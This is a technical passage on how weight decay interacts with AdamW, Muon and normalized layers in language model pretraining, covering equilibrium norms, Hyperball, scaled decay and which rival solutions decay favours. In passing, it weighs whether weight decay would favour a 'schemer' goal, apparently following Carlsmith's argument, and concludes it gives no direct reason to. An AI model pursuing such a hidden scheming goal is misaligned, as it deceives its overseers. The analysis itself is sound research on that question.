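Momentum reduces the angle the matrix turns per step but barely changes its norm. With the usual β₁ = 0.9, averaging makes each AdamW update about 0.23 times as large, but successive updates resemble one another and so add up. Wen and colleagues showed that the two effects cancel almost exactly in the norm. The angle per step falls to about 0.23·√(2ηλ), or 0.001 radians in this example, but over many steps the matrix turns as far as it would without momentum. If the gradients were pure noise, the matrix would turn about 68 degrees from its old direction (a cosine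 of 0.37) after one decay time.

According to *MuonGS* (Glentis, Li and Hong, 2026), van Laarhoven (2017) derived effective learning rates proportional to η/‖W‖² for SGD and η/‖W‖ for Adam. Wen and colleagues trace the equilibrium norm to later work, including that of Li, Lyu and Arora (2020). Kosson and colleagues then analysed the balance under AdamW, which they call rotational equilibrium, and found the angle √(2ηλ). Wen and colleagues extended the analysis to Muon. Their derivation assumes that gradients are pure noise, drawn independently and equal in size in every direction, which they describe as deliberately idealized.

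They also tested its predictions on language models trained with AdamW. Two runs had the same product ηλ, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The formulas predict the same rotation in both runs and twice the norm in the second. The training loss curves nearly overlapped, and the query and key norms in a middle layer were about twice as large in the second run. In a run with 1.2 billion weights, the norms of the query, key and value matrices rose during warm-up and then fell with the learning rate.

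How closely a run follows the formula depends on its total decay. The gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium value shrinks to e^(−2D) of its initial size, where D is the total decay so far. For Megatron-Turing NLG, with a total of 0.24, about 62% of the gap would have remained at the end, so the equilibrium formula is of little use for that model. The other runs in the earlier table had ample total decay to come close to equilibrium. Near the end of a run, the learning rate may fall faster than the norm can follow. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, found that this happened after about 300,000 of 376,000 steps in a run with Muon.

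"Equilibrium" may also suggest more stability than there is. Amin (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable*, solved a small normalized regression model exactly and showed that its equilibrium is unstable. With a constant learning rate and weight decay, the model never settles there and instead swings repeatedly. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports a related problem in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where training was disturbed when decay pushed a layer's norm below a stability limit for long enough. A norm that is too small makes the effective learning rate too large. The pronounced loss spikes disappeared when decay was applied only to the final layer, which isn't scale-invariant.

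### When updates push outward

The noise formula assumes that updates have no steady component along W. In practice they can lean outward, because an optimizer changes the gradient before applying it. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, derived the equilibrium for this case. If c is the cosine of the angle between the actual step and W, the norm settles at

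‖W‖ = ‖u‖·(c + √(c² + 2ηλ))/(2λ)

When c is far below √(2ηλ), this reduces to the noise formula. When c is far above it, the norm is about c‖u‖/λ and the rotation per step is about ηλ/c. A steady outward push therefore increases the matrix's norm and slows its rotation, which now depends on c as well as on η and λ.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced such a push in a language model with 17.65 million weights. They kept QK normalization in the network but computed the gradient as though the size each query is divided by were a constant. The gradient is then no longer perpendicular to the weights, because it is computed as if longer queries would sharpen attention. The query matrix's norm at the end of training rose from 8.6 to 36.5, and its rotation per step fell by about half. The average value of c was 0.20, nine times the threshold √(2ηλ). From the middle of training onward, the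 formula predicted the norm to within 10%.

In their ordinary runs, c averaged 0.033, against a threshold of 0.022 at the peak learning rate. This is consistent with noise plus momentum and need not mean there was a steady outward push. With momentum, W already contains the latest updates and the next update resembles them, so updates point outward on average even when the gradients are pure noise. By the formula of Wen and colleagues, noise alone gives a c of about twice √(2ηλ) when β₁ = 0.9, which is 0.045 at the peak learning rate and less as the rate falls.

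### Whether the norm still measures anything

If a weight matrix is scale-invariant, the loss doesn't depend on its size. Suppose one setting of such a matrix responds to the language tag and another responds to French words. Multiplying either setting by a positive number leaves its behaviour unchanged, so either can have any positive norm. The argument that weight decay favours the simpler mechanism because it has the smaller norm therefore fails for the overall size of these matrices.

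Experiments support this, including the paired runs of Wen and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of their model that kept only the part of the altered gradient that lengthens the query matrix. The matrix's norm ended up 3.5 times as large as in ordinary training, and the matrix rotated about half as much per step, but test loss differed by 0.003, too little to distinguish from zero.

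Weight decay can still influence what such a matrix computes. The total norm is redundant, but the function depends on how that norm is divided among directions inside the matrix. For example, a matrix that mostly reads the tag and one that mostly reads words can have the same total norm but behave differently.

This division of the norm among patterns changes because updates rebuild some patterns and not others. Decay alone wouldn't change it, since decay shrinks everything in the matrix at the same relative rate. Suppose a matrix is at its equilibrium norm and a word-reading pattern accounts for 10% of its squared norm. If updates stop rebuilding that pattern but keep rebuilding the rest, then after one decay time the pattern shrinks to 37% of its original norm and its share of the squared norm falls to about 1.4%, while the total norm stays the same. Noisy updates still change the same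 weights, so random values gradually replace the old pattern.

In a scale-invariant matrix, weight decay weakens patterns that the updates do not reinforce, whether those patterns are large or small. This is weaker support for the claim that decay favors simple solutions, because a mechanism would persist or fade depending on whether the updates keep reinforcing it, however simple or complicated it is.

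Zhang and colleagues also have some evidence that the way the norm is divided among directions matters even where the total norm does not. They measured the stable rank of the query matrix, which is its squared norm divided by the squared strength of its strongest direction. A low stable rank means that a few directions hold most of the norm. Training with the full altered gradient lowered the stable rank from 9.1 to 4.7 and raised the test loss by 0.060. When they removed the part of the gradient that increases the norm and kept the rest, the norm fell below its ordinary value, but the loss still rose by 0.074 and the queries of different tokens still pointed in more similar directions. These results come from altering gradients in a small model, so they don't show that weight decay would cause a similar change. The researchers also capped unusually large gradients, which affected about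 a third of the steps in the version without the norm-increasing part and may account for some of its higher loss.

### Hyperball and the decay hidden in a fixed norm

If the main job of decay in a normalized network is to control how fast the matrices turn, an optimizer can do that job directly. Wen and colleagues designed Hyperball, a wrapper around an optimizer such as Adam or Muon, for this purpose. It scales the update to a fixed fraction η of the weight norm, takes the step, and rescales the matrix to the norm R that it had at the start of training:

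W ← R · Normalize(W − η·R·Normalize(u))

Here Normalize divides a matrix by its norm, and η is roughly the angle in radians by which each step rotates W. Hyperball has no decay coefficient. Wen and colleagues apply it to the attention and feed-forward matrices and use ordinary Adam for embeddings and gains.

The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion weights and measured each method's gain as how many more tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. Muon gained 20–30% with Hyperball and about 10% with weight decay. The gain grew with longer runs. At 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. Across the tested widths and depths, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 2 to 4 with weight decay.

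Hyperball fixes the norm of W, but patterns inside the matrix can still fade. If an update of norm ηR is perpendicular to W, the step increases the norm from R to R·√(1 + η²). Rescaling the matrix to norm R then multiplies everything already in it by 1/√(1 + η²), or about 1 − η²/2, which is an implicit decay of about η²/2 per step. At a rotation of 0.005 radians per step, the decay is about 0.0000125, which gives a decay time of about 80,000 steps.

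Substituting AdamW's equilibrium rotation without momentum, √(2ηλ), for the angle gives an implicit decay rate of exactly ηλ, the same as explicit weight decay. So a matrix that turns at the same speed loses its unsupported patterns at the same rate under either method. If the updates point partly outward, with cosine c, the rescaling removes roughly a further ηc per step. A model trained without weight decay may therefore still have lost unused patterns during training.

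*Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) reports that fixed-norm and weight-decay training also produce similar results when they have the same effective learning rate in each block.

### Scaled weight decay

Another change keeps the decay term but weakens it faster as the learning rate η falls. At each step, Apte's scaled weight decay removes a fraction λη²/η_max of each weight instead of ηλ, where η_max is the peak learning rate. At half the peak learning rate, the decay is a quarter of its peak strength instead of half. Apte credits Defazio with proposing the same rule earlier, to counter the growth of gradients late in training.

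Apte tested both rules with Muon on four mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. The models had 73 to 932 million weights in total. Scaled decay matched ordinary decay's best loss in 22% to 29% fewer steps, or 264,000 instead of 374,000 in the largest model. Under ordinary decay, the typical weight size fell by about 60% from its peak, as the equilibrium theory predicts for a falling learning rate, while under scaled decay it stayed roughly constant.

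Apte used λ = 0.1 for both rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage a lower constant λ or a different learning rate schedule would have given.

The rule matters for selection because it reduces the total decay over a run. Over a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the learning rate averages 1/2 of its peak and its square averages 3/8 of the peak squared, so scaled decay totals three quarters of ordinary decay. The reduction is proportionally larger later in training, and the second half of the run receives only about 31% of its ordinary decay. If the ordinary total is 5, an update made at the halfway point keeps about 40% of its size by the end under ordinary decay and about 75% under scaled decay.

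Developers use the same kind of rule in very large runs, including Beam's. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduces a model with 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active for each token, pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. According to Apte, its developers used Muon with a decay step proportional to λη² and reported that the overall size of the weights stayed stable across runs of different lengths. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, also describes Inkling's decay as coupled to the square of the learning rate.

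### Letting the norm grow slowly

Glentis and colleagues question whether the norm needs to stay bounded. They prove that the sum of the effective learning rates over a run limits how far a matrix can move relative to its size. Without any norm control, Muon's norm can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The sum then grows only logarithmically, so the matrix can move little relative to its size late in training. This is a worst case, and they saw a smaller gap in actual pretraining.

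The MuonGS optimizer subtracts from each Muon update the part that points along the weight matrix W. With a constant learning rate, the norm of W then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Its developers estimate from experiments on language models with about 160 and 400 million weights that Muon with Hyperball would need up to about 15% more tokens to match the loss of MuonGS. MuonGS's advantage appeared in longer runs.

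Unsupported patterns fade more slowly under MuonGS than under Hyperball. If the raw updates are already perpendicular to W, MuonGS leaves an old pattern at its original size, but the pattern's share of the matrix falls as the rest grows. For example, if the first steps turn W by 0.005 radians and the learning rate stays constant, the norm has doubled after 120,000 steps and the pattern's share has halved. Over the same number of steps, Hyperball with a constant rotation of 0.005 radians would reduce the share to 22% of its original value. If the raw updates lean outward, MuonGS also shrinks old patterns directly, because it subtracts a multiple of W from each update.

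## Which solutions does AdamW's weight decay favour?

Some weights are not scale-invariant. In the French example, doubling the weights doubles the score, so decay can still affect the tag reader and the word reader differently, depending on their size. Plain SGD with weight decay ends at the mixture with the smallest norm. Language model developers use AdamW or Muon, and with these optimizers the same decay step can lead to a different mixture.

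### Weight decay and the L2 penalty

For plain SGD, weight decay is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. The penalty's gradient is λw, so with learning rate η it changes the weights by −ηλw at each step, which is the same as the decay step.

Adam breaks this equivalence because it also divides the penalty's gradient by each weight's typical gradient size, √v̂. If the typical size is 0.01 for one weight and 0.1 for another, the penalty shrinks the first at a rate of about 100ηλ and the second at about 10ηλ, whereas AdamW shrinks both at ηλ. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, point out that if Adam with a penalty converges, it does so where the penalized loss has zero gradient. What AdamW minimizes, if anything, is less clear.

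### Sliding along a line of perfect solutions

The loss in the French example is ½(2a + b − 1)², where a is the weight on the tag and b the weight on French words. The error, δ = 2a + b − 1, is zero everywhere on the line of perfect solutions.

The gradient is 2δ for a and δ for b. A gradient descent step therefore changes a by twice as much as b and leaves a − 2b unchanged. Only decay changes a − 2b, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ each step. So a − 2b shrinks to zero at rate ηλ while the loss gradient keeps the weights near the line, and they end at (0.4, 0.2), where a = 2b.

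Decay also pulls the weights slightly off the line. With λ = 0.1 they settle at about (0.392, 0.196), which gives a score of 0.98 instead of 1. Apte proved that with one weight and constant decay, gradient descent on a quadratic loss settles short of the minimum by a fraction that depends on λ and the curvature.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that this behaviour extends beyond two weights under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. When λ is very small, the weights first follow the path they would take without decay until they reach a set of minimizers. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift along that set in the direction that reduces the L2 norm fastest without raising the loss. The proof requires that the path without decay stays bounded and that the minimizers form a smooth surface with the loss curving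 upwards on all sides of it. The drift may not end at the lowest norm overall, since the weights could stop at a local minimum of the norm.

AdamW changes the direction of the loss step. The gradient on a is always twice the gradient on b, because both come from the same error δ. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, which is also twice as large for a, so the two updates are equal. The loss step therefore leaves a − b unchanged while decay shrinks it at rate ηλ, and the weights end at a = b = 1/3.

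| Solution | a | b | L2 norm | Largest weight | Score for untagged French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag reader | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gradient descent with decay | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| AdamW | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Word reader | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AdamW's solution has a larger L2 norm than gradient descent's, but its largest weight is smaller, and is the smallest possible on the line. Adam with an L2 penalty, the method that AdamW replaced, would still end near (0.4, 0.2). Xie and Li cite a similar contrast in linear regression, where Wilson and colleagues (2017) found that adaptive optimizers can converge to solutions whose weights all have the same magnitude.

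Some toy examples can't show whether AdamW's weight decay favours the solution with the smallest L2 norm or the one with the smallest maximum weight. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains a model with three weights on a single example, which any weights adding up to 3 fit perfectly. From every starting point, the model reaches the plane of perfect solutions and then moves straight to (1, 1, 1). That point has both the smallest L2 norm and the smallest maximum weight, because the three inputs are equal.

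### Gradient noise moves the target

AdamW arrives at equal weights only because the typical gradient sizes are in the ratio 2 to 1. Loshchilov and Hutter showed more generally that if each weight's typical gradient size s stays fixed, decay acts like a penalty on the sum of s·w², so the penalty is stronger on weights with larger gradients.

Wang and Ning (2026), in *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW*, let the typical size vary with the weights. At any resting point of their version of AdamW, each weight satisfies

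mean gradient + λ·(ε + √S)·w = 0

where S is the average squared gradient, including the part due to noise. Suppose that other text in each batch adds gradients to a or b that average out to zero. The loss and its slope are the same as before, but S is larger, and the balance moves:

| Typical gradient size, a to b | Resting point (a, b) | Score for untagged French |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | (0.44, 0.11) | 0.11 |
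| 1 to 1 | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.20 |
| 2 to 1 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 |
| 4 to 1 | (0.25, 0.50) | 0.50 |

Under AdamW, two networks with the same loss function and the same λ can end up with different mixtures of solutions because a weight's gradients are noisier in one network than in the other.

The optimizers can differ more when weights multiply one another, as they do in networks with several layers. Suppose the tag weight is a = a₁·a₂ and the word weight is b = b₁·b₂, with all four positive. The sum of the four squares is smallest, at 1, for the pure tag reader (a₁ = a₂ ≈ 0.71 and b₁ = b₂ = 0). For a = 0.4 and b = 0.2 it is at least 1.2, so gradient descent with decay favours the pure tag reader. AdamW gives all four weights equal updates if no other noise reaches them, so each ends at about 0.58, which again gives a = b = 1/3.

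Noise can also select a solution without weight decay. According to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025), when the training labels are noisy, Adam can settle at a minimizer only if a certain measure of curvature has no slope there along the set of minimizers. This measure is the sum of the square roots of the loss's curvature in each weight. In the two-weight example it equals 3 everywhere on the line, so label noise favours no solution over another. In the four-weight version it is 2 for the pure word reader, 2.8 for the tag reader and 3.5 for the four equal weights. If Adam reduces this measure, as the title suggests, label noise would push towards the word reader and away from the solution that AdamW's decay favours.

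### Xie and Li's theorem

The result most often relevant to the question of what AdamW minimizes comes from Xie and Li. They assumed full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset and the gradient has no noise. They also assumed that

- the weights converge to some point;
- the learning rate never rises, and its sum over the steps grows without limit; and
- AdamW averages squared gradients over at least as many steps as it averages gradients (β₁ ≤ β₂).

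Under these conditions, AdamW converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the original loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. At a KKT point, each weight either has zero gradient or sits at a bound with the loss pushing it further out. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), this point has the lowest loss possible within the bounds.

The reason is easiest to see for a single weight. Without noise, a gradient that keeps the same sign produces a normalized update of size 1, and decay balances it when |w| = 1/λ. A weight that settles at any smaller size must have zero gradient. Xie and Li first proved the result for an optimizer that uses only the signs of the gradients. Each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way towards the corner of the allowed box that lowers the loss fastest. This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classic method of constrained optimization.

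With λ = 0.1 the bound is 10. In a typical run, weights at the equilibrium norm are near 0.02, about 500 times smaller, so the bound hardly ever constrains them. In the French example it allows every perfect solution from a = −4.5 to a = 5.5, including both pure readers. It would single out (1/3, 1/3) only if λ were 3.

A lemma in the proof is more informative about selection than the theorem. It shows that the final weights equal the negative of the average normalized update, divided by λ, which agrees with the moving-average view of AdamW. In the French example, a and b receive the same updates, so they must end up equal, even though the weights are far from the bound.

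The bound has other uses. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, used AdamW's decay to show that a simplified transformer's weights stay within one fixed region throughout training. This gave them limits, the same at every training step, on how sharply attention can respond to changes in its inputs.

### Noise and finite time

Xie and Li tested the bound by training a two-layer transformer in full batch on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, for 12,800 epochs. They used λ = 1 and λ = 2, ten and twenty times the usual value, which puts the bounds at 1 and 0.5. The largest weight approached these bounds in three of their four settings. In the fourth, with the common averaging constants β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, it exceeded them because ηλ was too large compared with 1 − β₂.

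At η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1 that problem nearly disappears. Xie and Li also proved a bound that holds at every step for any sequence of gradients, including noisy ones. At these settings, the bound allows weights to exceed 10 by about 1% for each factor of e (about 2.7) by which the average squared gradient has changed since the first step.

Halving the batch in the Penn Treebank experiment made little difference, but Xie and Li think weights are unlikely to reach the bound when gradient noise is large. Noise then makes up most of the update's denominator, so the normalized update is far below 1. With λ = 0.1, a weight can stay at 10 only if the gradients agree completely at every step, whereas an average normalized update of 0.002 is enough to hold a weight at 0.02.

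Gradient noise may determine whether decay helps at all. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) proves that AdamW with large batches can reach solutions with poor test error even when λ is well chosen, while AdamW with small batches and suitable decay reaches nearly zero test error. In that setting, the network can fit noise in its training examples, which is less of a concern in one-pass training.

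The theorem also describes the end of an infinitely long run. Along the line in the French example, AdamW needs the same total decay as gradient descent to get close to its target. With a total decay of 0.54, the amount left in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pretraining when it moved to million-token sequences, a tag reader would get only to about (0.43, 0.14). With scaled weight decay, the weights could stay partway along the line however long training lasts. This would happen if the learning rate fell so that its sum was infinite but the sum of its squares was finite, because the total scaled decay would then be finite.

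AdamW's weights aren't guaranteed to converge. Wang and Ning constructed a loss with three weights and a single minimum that is flat (has zero curvature) in two directions. On this loss, AdamW's weights never settle for any sufficiently small λ. In simulations they circle near the minimum, because the typical gradient sizes change as the weights move, which keeps turning the update sideways. Wang and Ning also proved that, for small λ, the weights do converge if the minima and other critical points are isolated and each has at most one flat direction. Large networks have many flat directions, so this guarantee probably doesn't cover them. However, weights can still converge when there are two flat directions, and the analysis assumes infinitely small steps.

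### Muon limits singular values

A weight matrix stretches some input directions more than others. Its singular values are the stretching factors, and the largest is its spectral norm. The singular values of Muon's updates are all 1 (or nearly 1, because developers compute the updates approximately), just as the entries of AdamW's noiseless updates are all 1 or −1.

Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, showed that Muon with weight decay λ minimizes the loss subject to a spectral norm (largest singular value) of at most 1/λ. Their proof allows noisy gradients, but it requires learning rates whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. According to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), Sfyraki and Wang (2025) derived the same constraint using the Frank–Wolfe method.

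Apte gave a simple case in which the limit stops Muon from minimising the loss. If the loss is half the squared distance between W and a target matrix A, Muon with constant decay keeps every singular value of W at or below 1/λ in the long run. If A has a larger singular value, W does not converge to A, whatever the momentum or starting point.

In practice the limit is looser than 1/λ. Developers commonly multiply Muon's update for an m × n matrix by 0.2·√max(m, n), so that its entries are about as large as AdamW's, but they don't multiply the decay step. This raises the limit to 0.2·√max(m, n)/λ, which is 64 for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with λ = 0.1. Weights in Apte's largest run ended with a typical size of about 0.029 under ordinary decay, and a random matrix of that shape and entry size has a largest singular value of about 1.9. Trained matrices can have much larger singular values than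 random ones. Apte notes that the largest singular value can exceed 1/λ, or 10, in feed-forward layers, but 10 is still well below 64.

As with AdamW, a bound that rarely constrains the weights doesn't determine which of the rival solutions training reaches. In the French example, the mixture Muon reaches depends on how the two weights, a and b, are arranged. If they form a single row, Muon's update points the same way as the gradient, and decay leads to (0.4, 0.2). If they sit on the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix, Muon makes their updates equal, and decay leads to (1/3, 1/3).

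### The minimum-norm premise

Weight decay therefore selects the solution with the smallest L2 norm only when training is close to plain gradient descent, with small decay and ample time. Under AdamW, which of two solutions decay favours depends on how noisy the gradients on their weights are, as well as how large those weights must be. A mechanism that is rarely active may have small typical gradients, in which case AdamW's decay would penalise it less than its norm suggests.

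A small norm also doesn't mean few parameters, which is the kind of simplicity Carlsmith mostly uses. Suppose 100 weights feed equally into a score and must add up to 1. Gradient descent with decay and AdamW both give each weight 0.01, although one weight of 1 would be enough. When weights multiply one another, gradient descent with decay can concentrate a function in a few of them, as it did with the tag reader, but AdamW still spread the tag reader across all four. So even if a schemer's goal takes 50 fewer parameters, that gives no direct reason to expect AdamW's decay to favour it.

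## How does the pull of weight decay compare with loss gradients and noise?

The resting points in the French example depend on the assumption that every setting with 2a + b = 1 has exactly the same loss. In a real run, decay competes with any remaining gradients on the weights and random variation in those gradients from batch to batch.

### How much support a weight needs

A weight holds steady on average when its mean normalized update balances the decay term λw. With λ = 0.1, a mean gradient only 0.2% of the gradient's typical size is enough to hold a weight at 0.02. Halving the learning rate η doubles the time the weight takes to reach this balance point but doesn't change the balance point itself.

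At a ratio this small, almost all of each batch's gradient is noise. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses SignSGD, a simple relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. If the noise is Gaussian, the average step reaches nearly full size once the mean gradient is more than about twice the noise. Well below that, the average step is about 0.8 times the ratio of mean gradient to noise, so even a very weak mean gradient moves the weight in the right direction on average.

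Almost any consistent reduction in loss therefore outweighs weight decay. Larger batches let even smaller reductions outweigh it, because averaging over four times as many documents halves the gradient noise and leaves the mean gradient unchanged.

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of a mechanism that helps on one document in a million, with 100,000 documents in each batch. If all the other documents produce gradients on the mechanism's weights, those gradients act as noise. Under AdamW, the rare documents can hold a weight at 0.02 only if their gradients on it are about six times as large as a typical document's. If only the rare documents produce gradients on the weight, about one batch in ten contains any, and AdamW divides by a much smaller typical gradient size. The mean normalized update is about 0.3, enough to hold a weight of 3. So decay can remove a rare mechanism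 that shares its weights with common ones, but it has little effect on one with its own weights.

If a weight has no effect on the loss, the mean of u is zero, so the balance point is also zero. Decay is slow, but no gradient consistently opposes it.

### The noise floor

A weight without support does a random walk with a weak pull towards zero, rather than shrinking smoothly, because each batch still pushes it in a random direction. Its typical distance from zero is √(η/(2λ)), which is also the typical weight size at the equilibrium norm. For η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.022. The effect of its starting value fades over about one decay time.

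Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derived a more general formula for AdamW near the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. If h is the curvature of the loss along a direction and σ is the size of the gradient noise, the weight's variance along that direction is

(η/2) / (h/σ + λ)

Curvature and decay both pull the weight back, and their strengths add, so decay matters only where h/σ is not much larger than λ. As the curvature falls to zero, the variance approaches η/(2λ), so the spread in any direction is at most √(η/(2λ)). Simulations on bowl-shaped losses matched the formula, which assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere.

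Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) report in *Rotational Equilibrium* that even the cruder noise-only model predicted weight norms and rotation well in various trained networks.

A mean normalized update of 0.002 (the 0.2% figure) holds a weight at 0.02 on average, but noise moves the weight by about 0.022 in either direction. At any moment, the weight therefore looks much like one with no support from the loss gradient. The average exceeds the spread only if the mean normalized update is larger than √(ηλ/2), which is 0.0022 here. Unlike the balance point, this threshold depends on the learning rate.

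A mechanism that uses many weights is easier to distinguish from noise. Suppose two rival solutions differ by only 0.002 in each of 10,000 weights. The distance between them is 0.002 × √10,000 = 0.2, while the noise along the line that joins them is still 0.022. So the noise floor should be compared with the whole distance between the solutions.

Along a loss-neutral direction with equal noise on every weight, the probability of finding the weights at a given point is proportional to exp(−λ‖w‖²/η). Two points are about equally likely if their squared norms differ by much less than η/λ, which is 0.001 in this example. If they differ by 0.005, the point with the smaller norm is about 150 times as likely. The tag reader and the word reader have squared norms of 0.25 and 1, a difference so large that noise can't keep decay from selecting the tag reader. Lowering the learning rate to 0.00001 would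 let decay separate solutions whose squared norms differ by 0.0001, but the weights would then need about a million steps to settle.

This random walk requires noise along the neutral direction, and some neutral directions have none. If the only gradients on a and b come from the French score, only decay changes a − b under AdamW. The random walk occurs only if other text produces separate gradients on a and b.

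*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) examines a related case, in which a symmetry of the network makes the direction neutral. For example, if the score depends on the product a₁·a₂, doubling a₁ and halving a₂ leaves it unchanged. Noise and decay together then determine the relative sizes of the two factors. Strong decay makes them nearly equal, while strong noise can leave them far apart. Without decay, they settle where their gradient noise balances.

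Noise can also produce a steady drift, so decay isn't the only systematic force along a neutral direction. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* finds that this drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps. At η = 0.0001 that is 100 million steps, compared with 100,000 for decay, but the comparison depends on the size of the weights. With label noise and two factors of size w, the paper's formula implies that noise pushes each factor towards zero by about η²/(2w) per step, while decay pushes it by ηλw. Decay is 500 times stronger at w = 0.5, but the two are equal at w = 0.022, which is again √(η/(2λ)). Language modelling involves something like label noise, since the next token is never fully predictable, so the drift could be as strong as decay for weights of the size found in large models. Noise pushes small factors hardest and decay pushes large ones hardest, so they can favour different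 solutions.

### When one rival has a slightly lower loss

Suppose that a fraction p of French documents have no language tag. The word reader scores them correctly, but the tag reader gives them 0, which adds p/2 to the tag reader's loss.

How large a loss difference weight decay can override depends on the gradient noise. If every weight has the same typical gradient size s, AdamW's decay acts like a penalty of (λ/2)·s·‖w‖². Suppose gradients from other text have a typical size of 0.01 for both a and b. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is then lower for the tag reader than for the word reader by 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.75, or 0.000375. The word reader has the lower total of loss and penalty if p/2 is larger than that, meaning that more than 0.075% of French documents, or about one in 1,300, have no tag.

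The weights can also settle at a mixture, and the mixture shifts gradually as p rises:

| French documents without a tag | Resting point (a, b) | Score for untagged French |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.20 |
| 0.025% | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | (0.22, 0.56) | 0.56 |
| 0.5% | (0.08, 0.84) | 0.84 |
| 2% | (0.02, 0.95) | 0.95 |

The loss difference also makes the weights settle faster. With no untagged documents, they approach their resting point over about 100,000 steps at η = 0.0001. With 2% untagged, they take about 6,000 steps, because the gradient along the line is much stronger than decay. In a short run, or for a mechanism that appears late, a small loss difference may determine the solution before decay has any effect.

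In a large model, the weight decay penalty on each weight is equivalent to a very small increase in loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 100 billion weights, that a batch's gradient has norm 1, and that all weights have the same typical gradient size, about 0.000003. The penalty for keeping one weight at 0.02 is then equivalent to a loss increase of 6 × 10⁻¹¹. A mechanism that needs a million more such weights than an alternative would persist only if it lowered the average loss by more than about 0.00006. A gain that small would be hard to measure, but gradients can act on it.

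All of this assumes that a path connects the competing solutions along which the loss barely rises. If a ridge of higher loss separates them, weight decay can't move the weights across it unless the pull of decay exceeds the slope of the ridge. Which solution training ends in then depends mostly on which side the weights reached first. In a simple example with several basins, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues found that AdamW's averaging constants β₁ and β₂ affected which basin the optimizer settled in and how quickly, but not the loss within the basin.

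### How often do rivals tie exactly?

Many exact ties in loss are between weight settings that compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, or doubling one factor and halving another, changes the weights but not what the network computes. Decay may favour one such setting over another, but this has no effect on behaviour.

Rival mechanisms that behave differently on some inputs tie exactly only if no training document distinguishes them. Few correlations are perfect across trillions of varied pretraining tokens. A language tag will sometimes be missing or wrong, and the example above suggests that a small share of exceptions is enough to outweigh decay. Ties are more plausible between mechanisms that differ only on inputs unlike anything in the training data. They may also be more common in fine-tuning, where the data are narrower, but decay has almost no time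 to act there.

The competing solutions must also leave equal capacity for everything else the network does. Spare capacity is useful because language models underfit their training data, meaning that a larger model would reach a lower loss.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a tiny network that compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its solutions form regular polygons with one corner for each represented feature. The pentagon, which ignores one feature, has a loss of 0.069, and the hexagon, which represents all six, has a loss of 0.048. Representing the sixth feature therefore lowers the loss even though it crowds the others.

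If one mechanism uses less capacity than its rival, loss gradients may favour it because the freed weights can do other work, which is the reason Carlsmith found most compelling. However, gradients reflect only the effect of small changes to the current weights. Freeing capacity may not reduce the loss until another feature uses it, so the gradient towards the smaller mechanism could be zero at first. In that case, weight decay could start the shift towards that mechanism and loss gradients could then complete it.

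Competing solutions that use very different amounts of capacity therefore probably rarely tie in loss. Ties are more likely between solutions that differ by a few weights, because the gradient from saving so little capacity may be too weak to stand out from noise.

### Does enough data swamp weight decay?

Bayesian statistics offers a general argument against any lasting effect of decay. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability for each setting of the weights before seeing data. After n tokens, the posterior probability of a setting w is proportional to

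exp(−n·L(w)) × prior(w)

where L is the average loss. The data term grows with n and the prior stays fixed, so any difference in loss eventually outweighs any difference in prior. If weight decay amounts to a prior that favours small weights, 45 trillion tokens should make it irrelevant.

The argument fails because a fixed λ doesn't correspond to a fixed prior. Plain SGD with weight decay minimizes L + (λ/2)‖w‖², where L is a mean over tokens. Multiplying by the number of tokens n to match the Bayesian formula gives nL + (nλ/2)‖w‖², which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(nλ). The prior therefore gets narrower as n grows. With λ = 0.1 and 45 trillion tokens, its standard deviation is about 0.0000005, which would make an ordinary weight of 0.02 extremely improbable. To represent a fixed prior with a standard deviation of 0.02, λ would have to be about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

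Whether decay or the loss has the stronger pull therefore depends on the loss difference per token, not the number of tokens. More data can still help the loss by giving weak gradients more time to act, but it also gives decay more time.

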